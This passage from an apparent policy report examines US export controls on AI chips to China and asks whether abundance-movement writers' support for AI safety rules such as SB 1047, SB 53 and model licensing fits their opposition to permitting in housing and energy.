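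The conflict is smaller for power lines than for data centers. If AI development slows, a new line can still carry wind power to homes and electric cars, so someone who wants slower AI has little reason to oppose it. A gas plant beside a single data center is harder to justify this way.

Regulating models instead of buildings also works only if Congress does regulate the models. Congress passed BAAJA nine weeks after the senators introduced it, but the FRONTIER Act, the frontier safety bill introduced in July, was still not law.

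## Should the United States sell advanced chips to China?

Data centers need chips, and only a few companies can make the most powerful ones. Since 2022 the United States has used *export controls*, rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a government license, to keep the best AI chips out of China. The controls reduce trade by design, and American companies lose sales because of them. Even so, Noah Smith and Dean Ball, two of the writers who most want America to build more, support at least part of the controls.

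### How the controls work

Separate controls cover AI chips and the machines that make them. Smith (2026) wrote in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that there is very little debate about the machines. People mostly argue about whether Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, should be free to sell to Chinese companies.

China wants Nvidia's chips because it struggles to make good ones. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses lasers to help print microscopic circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China, so Chinese factories have had to rely on older equipment. The Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*, expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2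 percent of America's.

Chips offer unusually good leverage because somebody has to manufacture and ship them, whereas researchers publish many of their methods and anyone can copy a file. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress.

The chip rules limit performance, and Nvidia designs products to fall just below the limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the researcher Lennart Heim gave the example of the H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 limits. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule capped exports of each such chip at half of its American sales. CNAS calculated that China could buy almost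 900,000 H200s or their equivalent under the cap.

China seems to have bought far fewer chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips. In November, Nvidia told analysts that it was no longer shipping Hopper products to China. Its most advanced chips were still banned.

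### How Chinese companies get around them

The simplest way is smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. The estimate comes from their own data and may cover several years, but it suggests that smuggling and diversion have mattered more than licensed sales.

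Chinese companies can also rent computing power from chips outside China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, serves Chinese customers from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but the board soon reinstated him. On December 3, ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) covered his Senate testimony about smuggling.

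The government tried to close the rental loophole with a rule that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, with an exception for American companies operating there.

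Another way around the controls is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips, but it gets some of the benefit of the computing that went into the stronger model. Export controls on chips can't prevent this, so American AI companies have to spot suspicious accounts and close them.

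Export controls depend on state capacity as much as railways do, and the government created some of the gaps itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department acknowledged that by suspending a Biden-era rule it had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a license for over a year, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that favors tighter controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and, unusually, noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Days earlier the Treasury secretary had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

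### How large is the gap?

The Institute for Progress estimated that without any exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would have cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia's newest chips run much faster if developers accept less precise arithmetic, and nobody knew how many would.

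Sales to China can shrink the American lead quickly. Suppose American companies get 30 chips for every one that China makes. If Nvidia sells 10 of those 30 to China, America has 20 and China has 11, so the lead falls from 30:1 to less than 2:1.

The true gap in late 2026 must be smaller than 21 to 49 times, because both exports and smuggling took place, but it is probably still large. Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan say rival governments lag by months.

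These facts are compatible because a company needs a lot of computing power to train a model, then far more to run it for millions of customers or in thousands of agents at once. A country short of chips can concentrate what it has on a few training runs. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* similarly concluded that the controls had not stopped Chinese laboratories from making highly competitive models, but may have made it harder to deploy them widely.

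### Smith: keep the lead to prevent a war

Smith is the clearest supporter of the chip controls among the abundance authors. He wrote in Noahpinion in January 2026 that China can easily manufacture more than the United States, so America could win a war over Taiwan only if it had better technology and the war stayed short and limited. He thinks China's leaders are less likely to start that war while they fear that American AI might somehow defeat them. Delaying the war by five or ten years would help a lot, in his view, because China might get a less aggressive leader or its aging population might no longer want to fight.

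Supporters of chip sales usually reply that selling chips keeps China dependent on America. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that sales take money from Chinese chipmakers and pay for American research into the next generation of chips. On this view, a ban gives China's chipmakers a protected market. ITIF therefore supported the sales but opposed the 25 percent fee.

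Smith answered that China's leaders decided long ago to make their own chips and were unlikely to change course just because Americans wanted to keep them dependent on American ones. He said Chinese companies would buy every chip Huawei could make and then buy Nvidia's as well. His argument is the stronger one as long as Chinese factories can't meet demand, because extra customers don't help a chipmaker that already sells everything it can make. ITIF's point about revenue is also weaker during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell many of the same chips, or others made with the same scarce memory, to other buyers. Smith's argument and this reply to ITIF would both be weaker if China learned to make good chips in large numbers.

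In April 2026 Smith reviewed a debate between Huang and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Huang said that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, because it could link many older chips. Smith asked why, then, American companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips and why China would need them. Huang may still be right that China has enough computing power for a single training run. But he also said that Chinese researchers are "limited in compute," which supports the case for export controls.

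Smith called the argument about a military edge coherent but not a "slam-dunk," and he admitted in January that nobody knows how armies will use language models. If China expects to fall further behind every year, it may decide to attack Taiwan sooner, and Taiwan is where Nvidia's chips come from. Smith doesn't weigh this risk in these passages.

### Ball: control the machines properly

Ball told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that the controls on chipmaking equipment had large gaps. In his written testimony, *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball 2025), he explained that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on an older kind of ASML machine. The Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy some of these machines to make ordinary chips, but the buyers stockpile them or move them to advanced production lines. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials can't sell most of their equipment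 to China, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell tools that do the same job, so American firms lose the revenue and China still gets the technology.

He recommended diplomacy first. If that failed, the United States could use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control foreign goods that contain American technology or are made directly with it. In November 2026 senators were considering a bill to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

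Ball said the gaps had helped China make rapid progress, whereas Smith wrote two months later that Chinese chipmaking had stalled. Both are partly right. China has used older ASML machines to make nearly advanced chips, in small quantities and with many defects, but has struggled to go further without the newest machines. Chinese engineers have built a prototype of the newest kind of machine, but people close to the project told reporters that 2030 was a realistic date for working chips.

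Ball deliberately did not address whether the controls on AI chips are wise. He did say that they threaten the worldwide base of software and developers that keeps Nvidia and AMD ahead, so his testimony does not support banning the H200. His position on chipmaking machines is still notable because he is so wary of making AI companies ask permission, and a toolmaker that needs an export license has to ask permission for every sale.

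### Does it depend on whether AI is normal?

In his May 2026 essay, Thompson linked the view that AI is normal to letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. He concluded that AI is abnormal, and he thought self-improving AI might give one country a lasting advantage in global power. He didn't write that the sales are therefore indefensible, but it is hard to see how he would defend them.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also makes the decision depend on whether superintelligence is near. It argued that otherwise, strict controls might be ineffective and would cut American suppliers off from a huge market. It also argued that AI progress had plateaued, which the events of 2026 have disproved. That doesn't prove superintelligence is close, but it removes the reason Brookings gave for relaxing controls.

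Viewing AI as a normal technology also leaves the question open. Jet engines are a normal technology, and governments still control who can buy the military ones. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who believe AI is normal, point out that countries routinely restrict exports to protect a lead. Smith's argument about Taiwan requires AI to be useful in war but not to be superintelligent. He recommended Zvi Mowshowitz's longer analysis of the Huang debate but warned readers that it was very focused on superintelligence.

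### Different reasons for the same policy

People support the controls for different reasons. Smith wants a military lead, while Ben Buchanan's colleagues in the Biden administration wanted time. People who fear AI itself value time because a country with a comfortable lead can take the time to test its models before it builds stronger ones. Another motive is commercial. Ball warned that once China catches up, it will try to drive American chip companies out of business with subsidized exports, and Smith hopes that Chinese chips will become so specialized for their home market that they sell poorly abroad.

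These supporters would disagree with each other if circumstances changed. If China offered to accept inspections and slow its AI development in return for chips, those who want time for safety work might take the offer, while those who want a military lead would worry about arming a rival. If American companies used their lead to race even faster, those who want a military lead might be satisfied, but the time gained for safety work would be wasted.

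The controls have also worked better for some purposes than for others. According to AI Frontiers, they severely limited China's share of the world market for AI infrastructure, because Chinese cloud companies had no competitive hardware to install abroad. They have done less to preserve the American lead in AI models, if Chinese models really are only months behind. Outsiders cannot observe their effect on Chinese military planning.

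The other authors' general views don't show whether they would sell H200 chips to China. Klein complained to Buchanan that there was little AI policy beyond chip restrictions, but that complaint didn't judge the restrictions themselves. Hammond proposed in 2024 to identify frontier laboratories by their use of computing power, which shares a premise with export controls, but his proposal concerned domestic oversight. Pethokoukis's enthusiasm for growth could lead him to welcome the sales or to protect America's lead. Yglesias's September 2026 answer about an international slowdown dealt only with the economy.

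### Does the race rule out safety rules?

AI companies and investors often argue that America shouldn't regulate AI because China would then win the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war." In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

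Of the abundance authors, Cowen came closest to this view in 2023, when he warned that refusing AI might leave China to build it. His warning is an argument against stopping AI development, a much more drastic step than requiring companies to publish a safety plan.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argued that chip sales could affect the race far more than safety rules. He started from a tenfold American lead in computing power and estimated that the safety rules people were proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A 2 percent loss would turn a lead of 10 to 1 into 9.8 to 1. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes his argument as saying that export policy could swing the lead between 30 times and 1.7 times. Alexander accused some critics of inconsistency for opposing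 safety rules in the name of the race while supporting chip exports to China.

His figures are rough, but they don't have to be accurate for the comparison to hold. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can pay for some tests and a report.

The argument doesn't extend to rules that make companies wait. If China is only a few months behind, the delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's proposed waiting period could use up most of the lead. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause want China to pause too, and that the group Pause AI asks for a treaty. Anyone who wants America to slow down alone has to show either that the lead is longer than it looks or that losing it would be acceptable. Chip controls and domestic safety rules support each other here, because tighter controls would lengthen the lead and a wait would then use up a smaller share of it.

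Competition with China is also a reason to regulate security at AI laboratories. Klein, who complained that policymakers always put beating China first, still wanted officials to know whether the laboratories were secure against Chinese spies. If China stole a model, it would have the result of a training run without needing the chips. Anyone who thinks the race is decisive should want strict security rules for American laboratories. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against theft.

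Smith doesn't treat China's attitude as fixed, since he wants its leaders, too, to be "properly scared" of AI. This is in tension with his case for the chip controls, in which he wants those leaders to fear that American AI could win a war. That fear would give them a strong reason to build their own AI as fast as they can.

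## Are their AI positions consistent with their attacks on permitting?

Smith supports export licenses for AI chips, and Ball supports them for chipmaking machines, though both want Americans to need fewer permits to build. Opponents of AI rules see a similar contradiction in people who condemn precaution in housing but want it for software. Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint, that the abundance movement is too friendly to the AI industry to regulate it.

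### The charge from opponents of AI rules

On September 21, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Pethokoukis (2026) criticized the abundance movement in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*. He wrote that people across the political spectrum have "an aversion to the risk and disruption" of a dynamic economy, and that their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were inevitable. This describes the best-known abundance authors poorly. They have spent years asking homeowners to put up with disruption, and none of them is on record as wanting a permanent ban.

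Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who had interviewed Thompson about the book, made a more careful case while Congress was considering the 2025 moratorium. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, he called AI policy the movement's "inaugural, high-stakes test." He argued that procedures favor whoever has the time and money to master them, and that governments often lack the staff to run them. California, for example, has struggled to get its privacy agency fully working. Procedures also use up resources. Federal environmental impact statements for certain projects take three years on average and divert money and expertise from building, and some developers never apply at all.

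Frazier then asked readers to adopt "a strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis" toward state AI rules such as New York's proposed audits and Colorado's reporting duties. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and the R Street Institute's Adam Thierer predicted a "paperwork hell" that small companies would not survive. Thierer calls the precautionary principle the "mother, may I" approach, according to the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*.

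The presumption does most of the work in Frazier's argument. Decades of evidence show that zoning limits housing, but that evidence can't show whether a particular AI rule delays anything. Frazier's alternative is to set measurable goals and let companies decide how to meet them. That works well for harms that happen often enough to count, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careless company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance. Their chances of getting through five years without one are

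$$0.99^5 \approx 95\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.999^5 \approx 99.5\%$$

Both companies would probably have a perfect record, so a regulator could hardly tell them apart by results alone. The regulator would have to examine how the companies work, which requires some procedure.

### The charge from the left

The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* calls the movement's relationship with the AI industry a "glaring contradiction." It quotes Austin Ahlman of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, as saying that Silicon Valley's elites see abundance as an easy way to build AI "without any democratic discipline or oversight." Ahlman was a guest on the podcast of Marshall Kosloff, who had hosted the movement's 2025 conference. Kosloff recalled that when asked for the abundance position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that."

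Others in the movement disagree with Kosloff. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, lists AI as one of five core policy areas. The 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing, and one of its sponsors was a trade association that OpenAI, Google and Nvidia help fund. Much of the movement's other money comes from people in technology.

That is a reason to be suspicious, but a writer's funding is weak evidence of what the writer thinks. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that set up a $120 million abundance fund, also spends heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Klein himself told his audience in April 2026 who was paying for attacks on Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026) quotes him naming co-founders of OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir among the largest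 donors. The New Republic's article concedes that Thompson has written about AI's downsides.

The article makes a better point about data centers, which residents fight with public meetings, air quality standards and lawsuits. Abundance authors often blame these tools for the housing shortage. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI started running a data center without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, so even some city council members knew nothing about it.

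Thompson told DiResta and colleagues that the environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s did clean the air and water, and his proposal for housing "by right" would keep the building code. So he can consistently want a data center to meet an air standard without wanting its neighbors to be able to reopen the decision for years. But a project that needs no hearing gets less public attention, and people who don't know about a site can't report violations there.

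### Four objections to permitting

Wiener complained to Lawfare, in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), that both sides had described SB 1047 as a much bigger bill than it was. Opponents attached their fears to it and supporters their hopes. It is safer to look at what a rule would do than to sort people into those for regulation and those against it. The abundance authors' complaints about permitting provide four tests:

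- Too many parties can block a project. Klein found seven, eight or nine agencies involved in one public toilet.
- Nobody counts the cost of delay. Thompson told DiResta and colleagues that officials defer too much to the people they hear at a meeting. For each person there who speaks up for new housing, he said, a thousand voters outside want it too.
- Paperwork takes the place of results. A southern official told Thompson that the Commerce Department kept sending back his state's application for broadband money, and that three years later there was still no broadband.
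- Courts take the place of administrators. Thompson thinks liberals came to believe that doing good meant suing to stop construction.

The table applies these tests to an environmental review and three kinds of AI rule. The ratings are this report's own, and none of the authors has endorsed them.

| Test | Review of a power line | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 53 | Federal license for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
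| Can many parties block the project? | Yes | No, but many bodies could add requirements | No | Only if Congress involves several agencies |
| Does the cost of delay go uncounted? | Yes | Yes | There is little delay to count | Yes, unless the law requires officials to count it |
| Does paperwork take the place of results? | Often | Partly | Largely | Not if officials test the model |
| Do courts take the place of administrators? | Often | Partly | Rarely | Possibly, if outsiders can sue over a license |

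The SunZia power line did badly on all four. The Pentagon and New Mexico objected to it, tribes and conservation groups sued, and it began supplying clean electricity to a million homes 13 years later than its first developer had expected. Permits caused only part of that delay, but no agency was held accountable for any of it. Federal law requires officials to study environmental damage but not to choose the least damaging route, so they can approve a bad project even after studying it thoroughly.

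SB 1047 as introduced required no public hearings and gave neighbors no veto. A developer could certify its own model as safe, but if it couldn't do so before training, it had to follow all "covered guidance." The text quoted in Hyperdimensional defined this as recommendations from the federal standards agency and the state, standards that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognized, and standards from standards bodies. No single group could block a model, but together they could have produced a list of demands like the one attached to the broadband money.

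The draft also barred training while an unreasonable risk remained, and did not require anyone to weigh what the public would lose by waiting. Some of its duties aimed at results, such as protecting a model from theft and being able to shut it down, while others concerned documents. The developer had to review its safety plan every year, send any changes to a new state office within ten business days, and pay fees to support that office. Administrators would have written guidance, but judges would have decided disputes over whether a developer had "reasonably" ruled out danger.

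SB 53 easily passes the tests on blocking and delay, because a company doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. Outsiders have few ways to sue a company under it, since the attorney general seeks the fines. But SB 53 does worse on paperwork than any of the other AI rules. Wiener called it a transparency law and told Lawfare that "it's not mandating what they have to do." A company can comply with a document that promises little. The whistleblower protections do more, because they cover an employee who reports a serious danger even when nobody has broken the law.

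SB 53's burden is small partly because it requires documents instead of safer models. Thompson objects when governments require documents instead of results in broadband, which is awkward for people who prefer SB 53 because it is light. The documents could still be useful if they lead customers, courts or legislators to act.

A license could do better on paperwork, since officials could test the model instead of reading about it. It would do badly on delay unless Congress made them count the cost. An official who approves a dangerous model may lose her job, but nobody blames her for the medical research that a delayed model would have helped with. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a month to the public and a review takes three months. The delay costs $3 billion. If the review might prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it is worth the wait only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least

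$$\frac{\$3\ \text{billion}}{\$1{,}000\ \text{billion}} = 0.3\%$$

The figures are invented, and nobody can measure the reduction precisely. But people could at least argue about a written estimate, and reviewers of power lines seldom have to provide one.

A license could also lead to lawsuits. SB 53 requires no approval that an opponent could challenge. If a federal agency had to approve a model, a rival or an advocacy group could sue over the approval, as the tribes sued over SunZia, unless Congress limited who may sue.

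Whether an author's positions are consistent depends on which objection to permitting matters most to them. An author who mainly objects to multiple vetoes can consistently support requiring a license from one agency. That is harder for an author who mainly objects to delay, and an author who mainly objects to paperwork should have doubts about SB 53.

### Can the danger justify different rules?

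Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen have to address the conflict directly because Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds both progress and safety. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, they argue that safety is itself a kind of progress. They focus most of their AI work on preventing harm because the worst outcomes are so bad and companies have too little reason to prevent them. They compare this lack of incentive to the case of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. No company had an incentive to stop making them on its own, so governments had to act.

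They also admit that safety rules go wrong, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, which now holds up clean energy, and ethics boards that can delay low-risk research for months. But they argue that weak safety can be just as bad for progress. By their account, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced such a backlash that no new American nuclear plant came online for 30 years.

An environmentalist can reply that ordinary construction does permanent harm too. The tribes who sued over SunZia were worried about a valley whose cultural importance can't be restored, and neither can a demolished neighborhood. Delay can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die waiting for a drug. Permanence therefore doesn't distinguish AI from housing, and the defense has to rest on how large the harm could be and how likely it is.

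That is where the evidence is weakest. Matt Clancy, a colleague of Berger and Oehlsen, compared the benefits of science with the dangers that forecasters expected from it, and found the benefits far larger if he set aside the most extreme risks. Berger and Oehlsen see no principled reason to set those aside, and their biosecurity team thinks the forecasts greatly understated the dangers. Their solution is to spend about a fifth of their budget for improving scientific research on projects that also help biosecurity. Legislators usually can't balance risks and benefits the way a foundation can with its spending, because they have to decide whether to allow something.

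### Does it matter that there are only a few companies?

Rules for a few giant companies should do less damage than rules for thousands of builders. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a version of this argument for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), pointing out that governments already regulate whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A frontier AI developer can afford a compliance department, whereas someone who wants to build six apartments may give up on the project.

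Frazier and Thierer write that a start-up may pay more than $6,000 in legal fees to change its privacy policy. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $6,000 is about 0.001 percent of revenue. Much of the complaint about small companies therefore doesn't apply to SB 53. It is much fairer against Colorado's law, which covers many more companies.

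But regulating only large companies still affects others. If officials block a large developer's model, every hospital and start-up that wanted to use it also has to wait. A few large companies can also organize more easily than thousands of small ones to influence their regulator, which worries the left. And although nuclear utilities were large, with plenty of money and lawyers, the country still almost stopped building reactors.

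### Is one regulator a vetocracy?

One defense of their consistency is that a vetocracy has many parties who can say no, so a single agency with clear rules isn't one. Energy permitting offers some evidence for this, since gas pipelines, unlike power lines, need permission from only one federal agency. Klein's praise for the Federal Aviation Administration also fits this defense.

Nuclear power is again the obvious objection, because one very cautious regulator can block as much as fifty that disagree. The defense therefore depends on the regulator being competent, which is difficult to guarantee. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that one of the most annoying parts of writing a law is the fight over which agency will run it. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the weakness in ordinary government that makes restrictions on AI companies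 tempting would also make it harder to set up a competent regulator.

One federal agency might not remain the only one involved. In 2026 President Trump called off an executive order that would have let several national security agencies examine the strongest models before release. Companies' participation was supposed to be voluntary, but the *Washington Post*, quoted in *Who Should Regulate What?*, was relieved because it thought the system "could have hardened into a government chokepoint."

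### Will a small rule grow?

Many people who could accept SB 53 fear the rules that might follow it. Housing rules expanded in the way they fear. Few of the people who first voted for zoning or environmental review expected a fight over every apartment block, and the residents who benefited from the rules then defended them.

There is already some evidence for the fear that disclosure rules are a first step. Legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53, but in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, Wiener predicted that the audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. In June, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had supported measures like transparency laws partly to prepare for a fast reaction later, and that these measures "are not enough." An opponent who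 had this fear in 2025 was right about at least one important supporter.

Still, growth in regulation can be justified. Environmental reviews became longer largely because agencies feared lawsuits and tried to study everything, and that kind of growth happens whether or not the danger changes. Amodei asked for stronger rules after models became much better at hacking, and a government should strengthen rules when a danger grows, if the evidence is good. AI rules can also shrink, as California's did between 2024 and 2025.

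AEI, the think tank where Pethokoukis works, has published a list of technology policy reforms that abundance supporters and conservatives might agree on. It includes *sunsets*, which make Congress review a rule periodically, and *shot clocks*, which set a deadline for officials to decide. Both could limit growth, but they need care when applied to AI. If models were approved automatically on day 90, an understaffed agency could accidentally allow the release of a dangerous one. A deadline that required officials to publish a reason for further delay would be safer.

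The AEI list also favors liability over advance restrictions. That conflicts with Thompson's complaint about lawsuits, because liability leaves hard decisions to judges. Housing reformers want fewer suits from people who fear a proposed building, but they don't usually object when a tenant sues over a collapsed balcony. A similar distinction would let an abundance author support lawsuits over actual harm from AI while opposing suits to delay a release. However, liability offers little protection against a disaster that leaves nobody to pay damages.

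### The verdicts

Ball has explained his reasoning most openly. He praised Wiener's housing work in the same post where he attacked SB 1047, and his worry that early choices limit later ones is close to the usual complaint about zoning. He told 80,000 Hours that democratic governments are meant to be mostly reactive. He makes exceptions for well-defined dangers, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and sees parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity similarly. He would bet his own money on a forecast he was 60 or 70 percent sure of, but would want more confidence before recommending a policy that affects many people.

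He also said that evidence helped change his mind about frontier rules. About a month after the final amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason through problems, and he saw how quickly such systems would improve. So he accepted SB 53 because of this evidence as well as the bill's lighter design. His positions are consistent, though the complaint about paperwork could also apply to a bill built on disclosure.

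Hammond is consistent in a different way. His 2024 theses called for oversight of a few laboratories and deregulation in most other industries, and he explained why he drew the line there. His position depends on the argument that a few large companies are different, and it holds only if the number of companies overseen stays small.

Pethokoukis is consistent in opposing both permitting rules and AI rules. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (August 2026), he accused the "AI safety establishment" of printing "permission slips." He accepted that most people who oppose a nearby data center worry about power, land and water, but he thought professional activists were using those worries to attack AI itself. Even so, an activist's bad motives wouldn't show that a safety test is useless. The report cards he prefers could also become paperwork if nobody acts on the grades.

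Judging by his older statements, Cowen is consistent too. In 2023 he distrusted new state power over AI, and he wants a leaner government generally. But he has never thought every agency should shrink. For example, he is willing to give the Food and Drug Administration more staff.

None of the authors favors heavy rules for both building and AI. The New Republic's article comes closer, since it defends many of the procedures that abundance authors attack and calls for candidates to campaign on skepticism of AI.

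Mowshowitz wants to cut rules on shipping and housing but would let government block dangerous models because he fears extinction. Readers who share his view of the danger will find the two positions compatible, but others will share Frazier's complaint.

Yglesias has given a partial explanation. He compared people worried about AI to people who regulate power plants, meaning that they want to limit harm to others, which a housing reformer can accept. But regulators also often hold up useful construction by electric utilities, and his comparison doesn't show how AI would avoid similar delays. In his September 2026 column on *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, he wrote that he had only "dabbled" in writing about AI safety since 2021.

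Smith supports chip controls for a clear military reason. His call for regulation of AI models is harder to judge because he didn't specify what kind he wanted in his March 2026 post. Mandatory screening of orders for dangerous DNA would easily fit his record, but requiring a license for every model would need more explanation.

Klein wants AI rules early because he thinks, like Berger and Oehlsen, that a disaster would bring harsher ones, as it did for nuclear power. But Klein hasn't reconciled his 2023 advice not to fear imperfect rules with his later book about the damage such rules do. He could answer that he wants a standard that products must meet before sale, much like a building code, though in 2023 no company could have met the standard he had in mind.

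Thompson has left the most unexplained. He thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify extraordinary rules, which is a reason to treat it differently from an apartment building. But although he wants government to judge itself by results, he hasn't said which official would block a model, how long the decision could take, or who would assess the harm if it was wrong.

Wiener, a politician rather than one of the abundance authors, has written laws on both permitting and AI. Frazier asked him why he had spent so much effort on AI after working on housing and transit. Wiener said people inside the AI companies had told him the country was relying on voluntary promises. Mission Local (2026) adds that they feared cyberattacks, bioweapons and models that go rogue. Wiener's answer explains why he wanted a law, but not how he would keep it from growing into the sort of rule he has spent years overriding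 in California's suburbs.

Demsas and Piper have said too little about particular AI rules for a fair verdict on either.
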